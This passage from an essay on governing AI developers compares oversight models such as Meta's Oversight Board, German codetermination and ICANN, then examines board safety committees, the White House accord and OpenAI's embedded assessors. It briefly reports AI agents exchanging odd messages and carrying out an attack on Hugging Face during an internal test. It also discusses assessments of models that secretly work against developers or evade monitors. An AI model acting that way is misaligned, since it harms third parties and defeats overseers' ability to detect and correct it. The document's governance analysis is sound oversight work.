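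In October 2026 Meta removed accounts belonging to organisers of the "No Kings" protests against Trump, shortly before nationwide demonstrations, and blamed a technical error. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the removals in a public statement (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026) but had issued no binding ruling. The board had only recently taken on its first review of how Meta disables accounts, which Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, presented as a step towards greater transparency.

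The Oversight Board's power is also limited by its access to information. Meta must supply a basic file on each case, but it may refuse further requests if it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, or if it cites legal, privacy or safety concerns. An AI developer could use the same grounds to withhold most of the test results that a safety council would want.

The Oversight Board's bylaws protect it against the kind of change that removed Ben & Jerry's independent directors. Meta can change its commitments only with the trustees' consent, and it cannot withdraw a power it has granted unless two-thirds of the members agree.

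Funding is a weaker point for Meta's Oversight Board. Meta added $150 million to the board's trust in 2022. The board says Meta added another $30 million in 2024, while Reuters described that commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. Reuters also reported a further $13 million in May 2026, enough to keep the board running through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut the budget, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. Meta can't take back money already in the trust, and ignoring a ruling would embarrass it, but it can stop adding money and let the board run out.

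### Employees on German supervisory boards

German employees get votes at board level under a system called codetermination. A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. The supervisory board can also require managers to seek its consent for important transactions, but it may not manage the company itself.

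Under Germany's Codetermination Act of 1976, employee representatives hold half the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. In most companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, they hold a third. The board of a company with more than 20,000 employees has twenty members. Shareholders elect ten, and the workforce elects seven employees, including one senior manager, and three trade union candidates.

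The two sides are not quite equal, because of the chair. The supervisory board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, but if nobody reaches that, the shareholders' representatives choose alone. If a vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and if it ties a second time, the chair has two votes. Suppose the managers need consent for a product launch that the employee side considers unsafe:

| For the launch | Against | Result |
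|---|---|---|
| 10 shareholder representatives | 10 employee representatives | Tied twice, then approved 11 to 10 with the chair's second vote |
| 9 shareholder representatives; one abstains | 10 employee representatives | Refused, 10 to 9 |
| 9 shareholder representatives | 10 employee representatives and one shareholder representative | Refused, 11 to 9 |
| 10 shareholder representatives and the senior manager | 9 employee representatives | Approved, 11 to 9 |

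Employees cannot stop the launch alone, but they can if they persuade one person on the shareholders' side to abstain. Under the same rule, they cannot force a launch that the shareholders unanimously oppose.

### What employee representatives change

Companies with employee representatives on their boards differ in size, age and industry from those without, so simply comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of representation. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining instead used a German reform. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones kept the obligation. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly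 after it. As a check, they looked for similar differences among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

The study found that employee board seats had no effect on wages, on the gap between high and low earners or on the share of the company's income that went to workers. Investors had not pulled out either. If anything, companies with employee representatives invested more in buildings and equipment. This is good evidence against the fear that staff would use board seats to drain the company of money. But employees held only a third of the seats in these companies and could always be outvoted, so the result may not apply to a board where they hold half.

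There is much less evidence on safety. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a law that, from 1991, gave employees representation in Finnish companies with at least 150 staff. The law had at most small benefits for workers' health, job security and satisfaction. Interviews suggested that representation did more to help people share information than to increase their power. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) found that German companies where employees had more influence on the board were more likely to adopt concrete social policies, such as targets for cutting emissions. This is a correlation, and employee influence may be strongest in companies that would have adopted such policies anyway.

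None of these studies measures harm to people outside the company, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack using an AI model. The Finnish result is still encouraging on one point, because OpenAI's directors in 2023 lacked information more than votes.

### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen gave its employees more influence than almost any other large company and still carried out one of the worst corporate frauds in recent decades. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated that the extra pollution from affected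 cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe.

Employees held ten of the twenty seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and Lower Saxony, the company's home state, held two more, so together they had a majority. A special law requires a two-thirds vote of the board to build or move a factory, which means the employee members can block either.

They used this power mainly to protect jobs. As recently as December 2024, Volkswagen agreed with its union to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies or immediate factory closures. The employee side had no comparable reason to inspect engine software, because "clean diesel" cars sold well and kept factories busy. The people who breathed the fumes had no seat on the board.

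In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), law professor Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen blamed Volkswagen's board structure for its emissions scandal. In their view, the board was divided between a controlling family and a state and workers who both wanted to protect jobs, so it had too few independent members to watch the managers. That explains why the board was a poor monitor, but codetermination was only one part of that explanation. Employees also had no board seats at Boeing or at Cummins, an American engine maker that agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over similar allegations, without admitting wrongdoing.

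In the American criminal case against Volkswagen, prosecutors described a scheme run by engineers and their supervisors, and did not accuse the supervisory board of taking part. Some engineers had objected to the emissions software years earlier, but their superiors told them to carry on. Employee representation might have helped here, since an engineer may find it easier to approach a colleague on the board than an outside director. But that colleague must also be independent of management. A decade before the emissions scandal, Volkswagen had secretly paid for luxuries for members of its works council, which represents employees in the workplace. A court convicted the council's former head, who had also sat on the supervisory board.

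Employee seats therefore seem to work best for dangers that employees face, or that they know about and have no stake in hiding. Staff at AI developers often own shares, which gives them a stake in hiding dangers.

### Governments and users at ICANN

Governments advise ICANN, a nonprofit in California, through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which has no vote on the board. If the board wants to act against the committee's advice, it must say so and give its reasons. If no committee member formally objected to the advice when it was adopted, the board can reject it only with at least 60 per cent of its votes. The board and the committee must then try in good faith to find a solution that both can accept.

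ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. Rejecting the advice takes 60 per cent of them, which means ten votes, one more than a bare majority of the full board. The extra vote matters only when the board is almost evenly split. The duty to give reasons applies to every rejection and probably does more to make directors engage with the advice.

A protected adviser can also have too much influence. In 2013, before ICANN required a 60 per cent board vote to reject consensus advice from its Governmental Advisory Committee, the committee advised it to refuse Amazon's application to run web addresses ending in ".amazon". Brazil and Peru had objected because the name belongs to a region of South America. ICANN's board followed the advice. Amazon challenged the decision, and in 2017 an independent panel ruled that the board should have examined for itself whether there was a good public policy reason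 to refuse. ICANN approved the application two years later. The case suggests that directors should have to give reasons for accepting important advice as well as for rejecting it.

ICANN has also tried letting internet users elect directors. In 2000, anyone over 16 with an email and postal address could register to vote online for five directors, one from each region of the world. More than 158,000 people registered and about 34,000 voted. Only 130 of the votes came from Africa. Campaigns in a few countries signed up large numbers of voters, so the results depended heavily on who had organised best.

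ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued in 2002 that global online elections could not produce a representative board and were too easy for an organised group to capture. That year ICANN replaced the elections with a nominating committee, which now chooses half of the directors, and a separate committee that advises on behalf of users. Critics saw this as an excuse to get rid of independent-minded directors, two of whom had been outspoken opponents of ICANN's management. But representative elections were still hard to hold, because nobody had a list of the world's internet users and most users did not know that ICANN existed. Since 2010, users' organisations have chosen one voting director.

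### Who would count as affected by an AI developer

A chatbot's users are easy to identify because they have accounts, but the people it could harm most may never have used it, such as hospital patients affected by a cyberattack. An election among users would exclude those people, and one open to everyone would probably repeat ICANN's experience on a larger scale.

Even codetermination, which has a clear electorate, can exclude much of a company's workforce. Employees of a German company's foreign subsidiaries normally cannot vote or stand in elections for its supervisory board. The European Court of Justice accepted this in 2017, in a case about the travel company TUI, most of whose employees worked outside Germany. An AI developer that gave votes only to its direct employees would leave out the contractors who label its data and test its models for harmful answers, and who may see dangers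 that its engineers do not.

Appointment by existing institutions is more practical. Hospitals, trade unions and consumer groups could nominate people through their national associations. These bodies already have members and some way of removing a leader who fails them. The developer should not choose among their nominees, because it would prefer the most agreeable. Choosing people by lot can produce a more ordinary cross-section of the public, but they would need training and would have no organisation to support them when managers pressed them.

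Governments have the best claim to speak for the public, but they also buy AI systems and may want powerful ones for their armed forces. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving governments a minority of the seats on AI developers' boards, which would bring that conflict of interest into the boardroom.

### Secrets and speed

A body with power over releases would have to see material that a company could not publish, such as instructions for getting past an AI model's safeguards. All three arrangements limit what representatives may reveal. Members of the Oversight Board deliberate in private and handle users' data under Meta's security rules. German employee representatives have the same duty of confidentiality as shareholders' representatives, even towards the colleagues who elected them.

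Secrecy makes it harder for voters to judge their representatives. An employee director who agreed to a risky launch after reading a secret report could not explain the decision to the staff. One solution is to keep the technical details confidential but publish the vote, the general reasons and any dissent, much as the Oversight Board publishes minority views without naming the members who hold them.

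Any binding review of model releases would have to happen before release, because a developer cannot undo a cyberattack that its model made possible. Meta, by contrast, can restore a wrongly deleted post after three months, and the delay does limited damage. The review would also need a deadline short enough that the developer could not fairly complain of endless delay. Even the Oversight Board's 30-day procedure would be long for a developer that releases models every few months.

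ICANN's rule would be easier for an AI developer to adopt than a full veto. Delaware's section 141(b) lets a company's charter or bylaws require more than a simple majority for board decisions. Suppose Anthropic's charter required a board vote on any release that an outside council had unanimously warned against. To go ahead, the directors would have to approve the release by at least 60 per cent and publish their reasons. On a full board of seven, that would take five votes instead of four. The council would not exercise any of the board's powers, so its members could probably avoid a director's duties. The rule would work only if managers had to show the council the model before releasing it.

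### The loyalties of a representative director

An employee representative on a German supervisory board has the same duties as every other member and must act in the interest of the company as a whole. Delaware law is similar, but the German definition of the company's interest includes the workforce, which gives the representative more room than Delaware's focus on stockholders would. Representatives still come into conflict with shareholders. Frank Bsirske led the trade union Verdi while serving as deputy chair of Lufthansa's supervisory board. After Verdi called strikes at German airports, Lufthansa's shareholders refused in 2003 to give him the vote of approval that board members customarily receive each year.

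Bsirske kept his seat, and the refusal carried no direct legal penalty. A Delaware director in his position would run a greater risk. Directors who deliberately hurt the company to help the group that chose them would be disloyal, so an exculpation clause would not protect them. Investors commonly choose directors of Delaware companies, and courts hold those directors to the same standard. Boards are therefore already used to directors with divided loyalties, but only to those chosen by investors.

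A PBC could reduce the conflict for safety representatives by naming safety in its charter as part of its public benefit. A director chosen by hospitals could then argue that a delay would serve the company's own purpose. Naming safety would do less for a director chosen by customers who wanted lower prices. Both directors would have to drop their group's demands if they honestly concluded that the demands would damage the company and its mission, even though that is when the group would most want them to hold firm.

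A separate council avoids this problem because its members can owe their loyalty to the people they represent. The company would need a contract or a charter provision to make the council's decisions binding. Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders, so a trust that held a single share on the council's behalf could probably sign one. The members would then have real power and, unless the contract said otherwise, very little liability. Stockholders might object most strongly to this, and their objection is fair if the council can cost the company billions.

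### Safety against jobs, access and price

Giving more groups a vote does not always add votes for caution. Imagine a nine-member council with three people chosen by staff, three by business customers and three by public health and consumer groups. The company wants to release a model that does routine programming at half the usual price but could help criminals attack hospitals. The staff expect the launch to raise the value of their shares, and the customers want the cheaper service. If each group follows its interests, the council approves the release six to three, and the company can claim that stakeholders consented.

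A different voting rule would let the public members act without persuading anyone else. For example, any three members could be allowed to delay a release for 60 days and demand a written answer. The company could then fix the problem or publish its reasons for going ahead. Such a rule is deliberately one-sided, because members can delay a release but cannot force one.

The power to delay a model's release has drawbacks, some of which would fall on outsiders. A model that can find flaws in hospital software can also help hospitals repair them, so a delay gives attackers with other tools more time to exploit them. Patient groups might want faster access to a model that helps design medicines, even at some risk to other people. A small group could also use the power to bargain, for example by holding up a safe model until the company promised not to cut jobs. Limiting the length of delays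 would reduce these problems, as would requiring objections to concern a listed type of serious harm.

With such a limit, the council would resemble the Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on a narrow question. It would also share the Oversight Board's weakness, because the company would still decide everything outside the list.

### Proposals for seats and outside review

The best-known American proposal for employee seats is Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018. It would let employees elect at least 40 per cent of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and would require all directors of these companies to consider everyone the company affects. It would cover both OpenAI and Anthropic. On a board of ten, four employee directors would need two more votes to win a majority, so they would have less power than their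 counterparts at Volkswagen.

German evidence gives little support to investors' usual objection that employees would protect jobs and wages at the expense of growth, at least where employees hold a third of the seats. At an AI developer, a more serious objection is that staff with valuable shares may want growth too much. A company could give votes only to employees who hold no shares, or weight employees' votes in proportion to what they have pledged to charity, as Anthropic does with its Class E stock. But either rule would disenfranchise many of the engineers who know the models best.

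The Oversight Board has shown an interest in AI. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, said that the board would share with AI developers what it has learned from social media. Platformer reported that one option is for the board's trust to create a new organisation that would do similar work for other technology companies.

Such an organisation could hear appeals from people whom a chatbot had wrongly refused or whose accounts a developer had closed, because these cases resemble the ones it already handles. It would need different experts to judge whether a model could evade its monitors, since its members' knowledge of free expression would be little help. If several developers funded it, no single one could threaten its survival by withdrawing, but each would want to be certain that its secrets did not reach the others.

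## Board safety committees and the outside auditors who report to them

Directors can only act on dangers they have heard about. Most of what reaches a board passes through managers, who may have missed a fault, misjudged it or kept quiet about it. OpenAI's directors, for example, may never have heard of the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack. To learn of dangers in time, a board needs sources that managers do not control, such as an internal team that checks the safeguards, outside assessors, and employees who can report a danger without losing their jobs.

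### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

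1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
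4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

An outside auditor adds little if they see only what the internal team has already found. Suppose the internal team misses one serious fault in three. If the auditor runs separate tests and independently misses one in three as well, one fault in nine escapes both. If the auditor only reads the internal team's file, one in three still escapes, because the missed faults aren't in the file. Real testers tend to overlook the same subtle faults, so with separate tests the share that escapes both would be between one in nine and one in three.

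The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards, but the law firm analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, so a company that prefers its own standards has a defensible reason to keep them.

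Directors take the last of the four steps, and the accord does not reserve seats on their committee for users, employees or the people a model might harm. The federal government may instead hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days to consult these groups, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities.

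### The signatories' boards

A committee's independence depends largely on who can remove its members. The table shows who elects the directors at each signatory and which existing committee comes closest to the accord's fourth layer, though a company may designate a different committee.

| Signatory | Who elects the directors | Closest existing committee |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes | Risk and compliance committee, promised in a 2025 settlement |
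| Meta | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes | Audit and risk oversight committee |
| Nvidia | Stockholders, with one vote a share; Jensen Huang owns less than 4 per cent | Audit committee |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Stockholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Audit committee |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | SSC, at the Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and other stockholders, led by the founders | Safety and risk committee |

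The first four companies have conventional boards, with no separate mission to protect. American stock exchanges require a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, even when one person controls the votes. At least one member must understand finance, but none has to know anything about AI. The exchanges judge independence mostly by a director's jobs and business dealings with the company, so a founder's old friend can qualify.

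If Meta's committee insisted on a three-month delay and Zuckerberg disagreed, he could replace its members at the next annual election without any other stockholder's support. Page and Brin could do much the same at Alphabet if they voted together and a few other stockholders joined them. A founder with this much power can also protect a cautious committee from impatient investors, so whether the arrangement leads to caution depends on the founder.

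Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have to persuade investors to remove a director, so the board's committee has more protection from him but less from investors. Nvidia also profits when other companies buy more chips to train larger models, so its directors could oversee Nvidia's own models carefully and still have a financial reason to want other developers to move faster.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, is incorporated in Texas. Texas law makes directors harder to sue than Delaware law does, and it lets a listed company require stockholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent of its stock, before they can sue on its behalf. If a safety committee at SpaceX did nothing, it would face little risk from investors or courts as long as Musk was satisfied.

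Two of these companies have set up board committees under legal pressure. Alphabet settled a stockholders' suit over alleged antitrust violations by promising to set up a risk committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook, now Meta, to create a privacy committee of independent directors as part of a $5 billion settlement. An outside assessor must report directly to that committee every quarter, and the commission can approve or remove the assessor. This arrangement closely resembles the accord's last two layers, except that a federal agency can enforce it.

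### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a developer and see material that outside testers normally do not. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's assessors would have "employee-like access". OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to its commitments under the accord.

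| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
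| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

The subjects of the four assessments are well chosen, since a model that deceives its developer could also mislead the people who report to the board. But as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If the company broke SB 53, a director's liability could depend on whether it had followed them, and an auditor could check much of this by comparing the published framework with internal records.

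The assessors' access falls well short of an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to Slack, where staff message one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

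These limits matter because an assessor is most useful when staff mention something nobody had thought to ask about. For example, an engineer who had seen agents exchanging odd messages in May 2026 might have told an assessor over lunch. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor would have had to involve OpenAI before following up.

Time is another constraint. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The new assessments last weeks or months, which should let people read more of the evidence themselves.

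Apollo was in dispute with OpenAI by early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer, which covered the company's largest run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Without one, it is hard to judge who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

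### What assessors may publish and whom they tell

Apollo Research's assessors write their own reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

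Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large exception, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before assessors disclose them, according to the principles summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible, because attackers could exploit an unrepaired fault.

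Directors can learn more than the public, because Transluce, an outside assessor, will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company and then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee. This arrangement improves on the committee chair's right to receive whatever OpenAI's other directors receive, because managers do not decide what goes into an assessor's report.

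Goodfire's work is closer to technical help for management, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence for a board that wants to know whether those researchers have missed something. To help the board find out, each assessor should have the same reporting line to the SSC that Transluce has.

OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Its protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers worry that assessors could take secrets to competitors, and have discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from working for two developers at once. Such a ban could leave too few qualified assessors.

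Anthropic's equivalent was less developed when Reuters described it in October. Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. It was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, so it had not decided whether a board committee would hear from them directly. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic and announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Directors who read Faculty's report should take that relationship into account, although it does not make Faculty's work unreliable.

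### Audit laws and whistleblowers

A developer can end a voluntary assessment or narrow it when the contract comes up for renewal. Illinois has started to remove that option with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits. Crowell & Moring mention no other state whose AI safety law requires audits. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would write into law a combination of internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation similar to the accord's.

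Requiring audits and approving auditors solve different problems. A developer that must hire an auditor can still choose a lenient one. Approving auditors helps little if nobody has to hire them, or if they may examine only what the developer offers. Either measure informs a board's decision only if directors receive the audit report before they decide. An annual audit could easily miss a model that a company trains and releases between two visits.

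Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an order to stop it and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

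The act also requires a large developer to let these employees report a danger anonymously and to update them each month on its response. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

This might not have helped in the summer of 2026. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An engineer puzzled by messages between agents might not have seen them as a sign of such a risk. A quarter is also longer than the nine weeks between the first sign and the attack. The protection does not cover contractors or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, and outside assessors are not among the people staff may tell.

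That last omission matters at OpenAI, which recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in connection with an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have had good grounds, because a developer has to protect its secrets. But other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor, even where the company's protocol allows it. A developer could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to retaliate against anyone who answers an assessor's questions honestly.

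### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The company can also shape the result without pressuring the auditor, by choosing what to show and which questions to ask. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules.

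Meta's history supports the objection. Before 2019, a Federal Trade Commission order required the company, then called Facebook, to obtain outside privacy assessments, and it hired the accounting firm PwC to do them. PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The commission responded in its 2019 order by forbidding the assessor to rely mainly on what management said.

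The best experimental evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Smoke is far easier to measure than an AI model's intentions, and a second measurement can show who was wrong, but the effect of changing who chooses and pays the auditors is still too large to dismiss.

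Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a flawed audit may still find real faults. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in an earlier exercise, and that OpenAI says it has since fixed them. Assessors also have reputations to protect, and their right to say publicly what they could not examine makes it harder to present a narrow audit as a finding that nothing is wrong. Few people can do this work, so auditors cannot yet be chosen at random from a large pool.

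Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from donations by Anthropic employees. The donors have no editorial control. A nonprofit that depended on unpaid work might also lack the staff to examine every major model, which could harm safety more than charging a modest fee would.

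Financial auditing offers a possible compromise. Since 2002, American law has required a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, although the money still comes from the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could likewise choose the assessors, agree on the scope of their work and approve any redactions. Managers would then have to take any objections to the committee. This arrangement would work less well at Meta or SpaceX, where the person who runs the company can also replace the committee. A regulator with the power to reject an auditor would be more effective there.

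### Independent evidence or a wider council

Outside evidence is more useful than a broader council for detecting dangers hidden in a model or its safeguards. A teacher, a patient or a trade unionist would be no more likely than a director to notice a monitor's blind spot, while an assessor with the right records might find it in a week. A specific finding would also be harder for directors to explain away than a council's general unease.

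Assessors tend to find only the kinds of danger they have been asked to look for. OpenAI's four assessors are examining deception, misbehaviour during training and the quality of its safeguards. None of these covers emotional dependence on a chatbot, which was the main concern the company's well-being council had about adult mode. A test of whether Axon's drone fired accurately would not have shown the company's directors how police were likely to use it. People who know how a product will be used in everyday life can suggest questions that technical staff would not.

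A council could do more for safety by helping to set the scope of an audit than by adding members to comment on the result. It might have the right to ask the outside auditors two questions a year and to receive the same answers as the board committee, under the same duty of confidentiality. If a developer can afford only one reform at first, and its greatest fear is a model that evades control, it should pay for the auditors. Without them, even a council drawn from every affected group would have to rely on the managers' own account of the risk.
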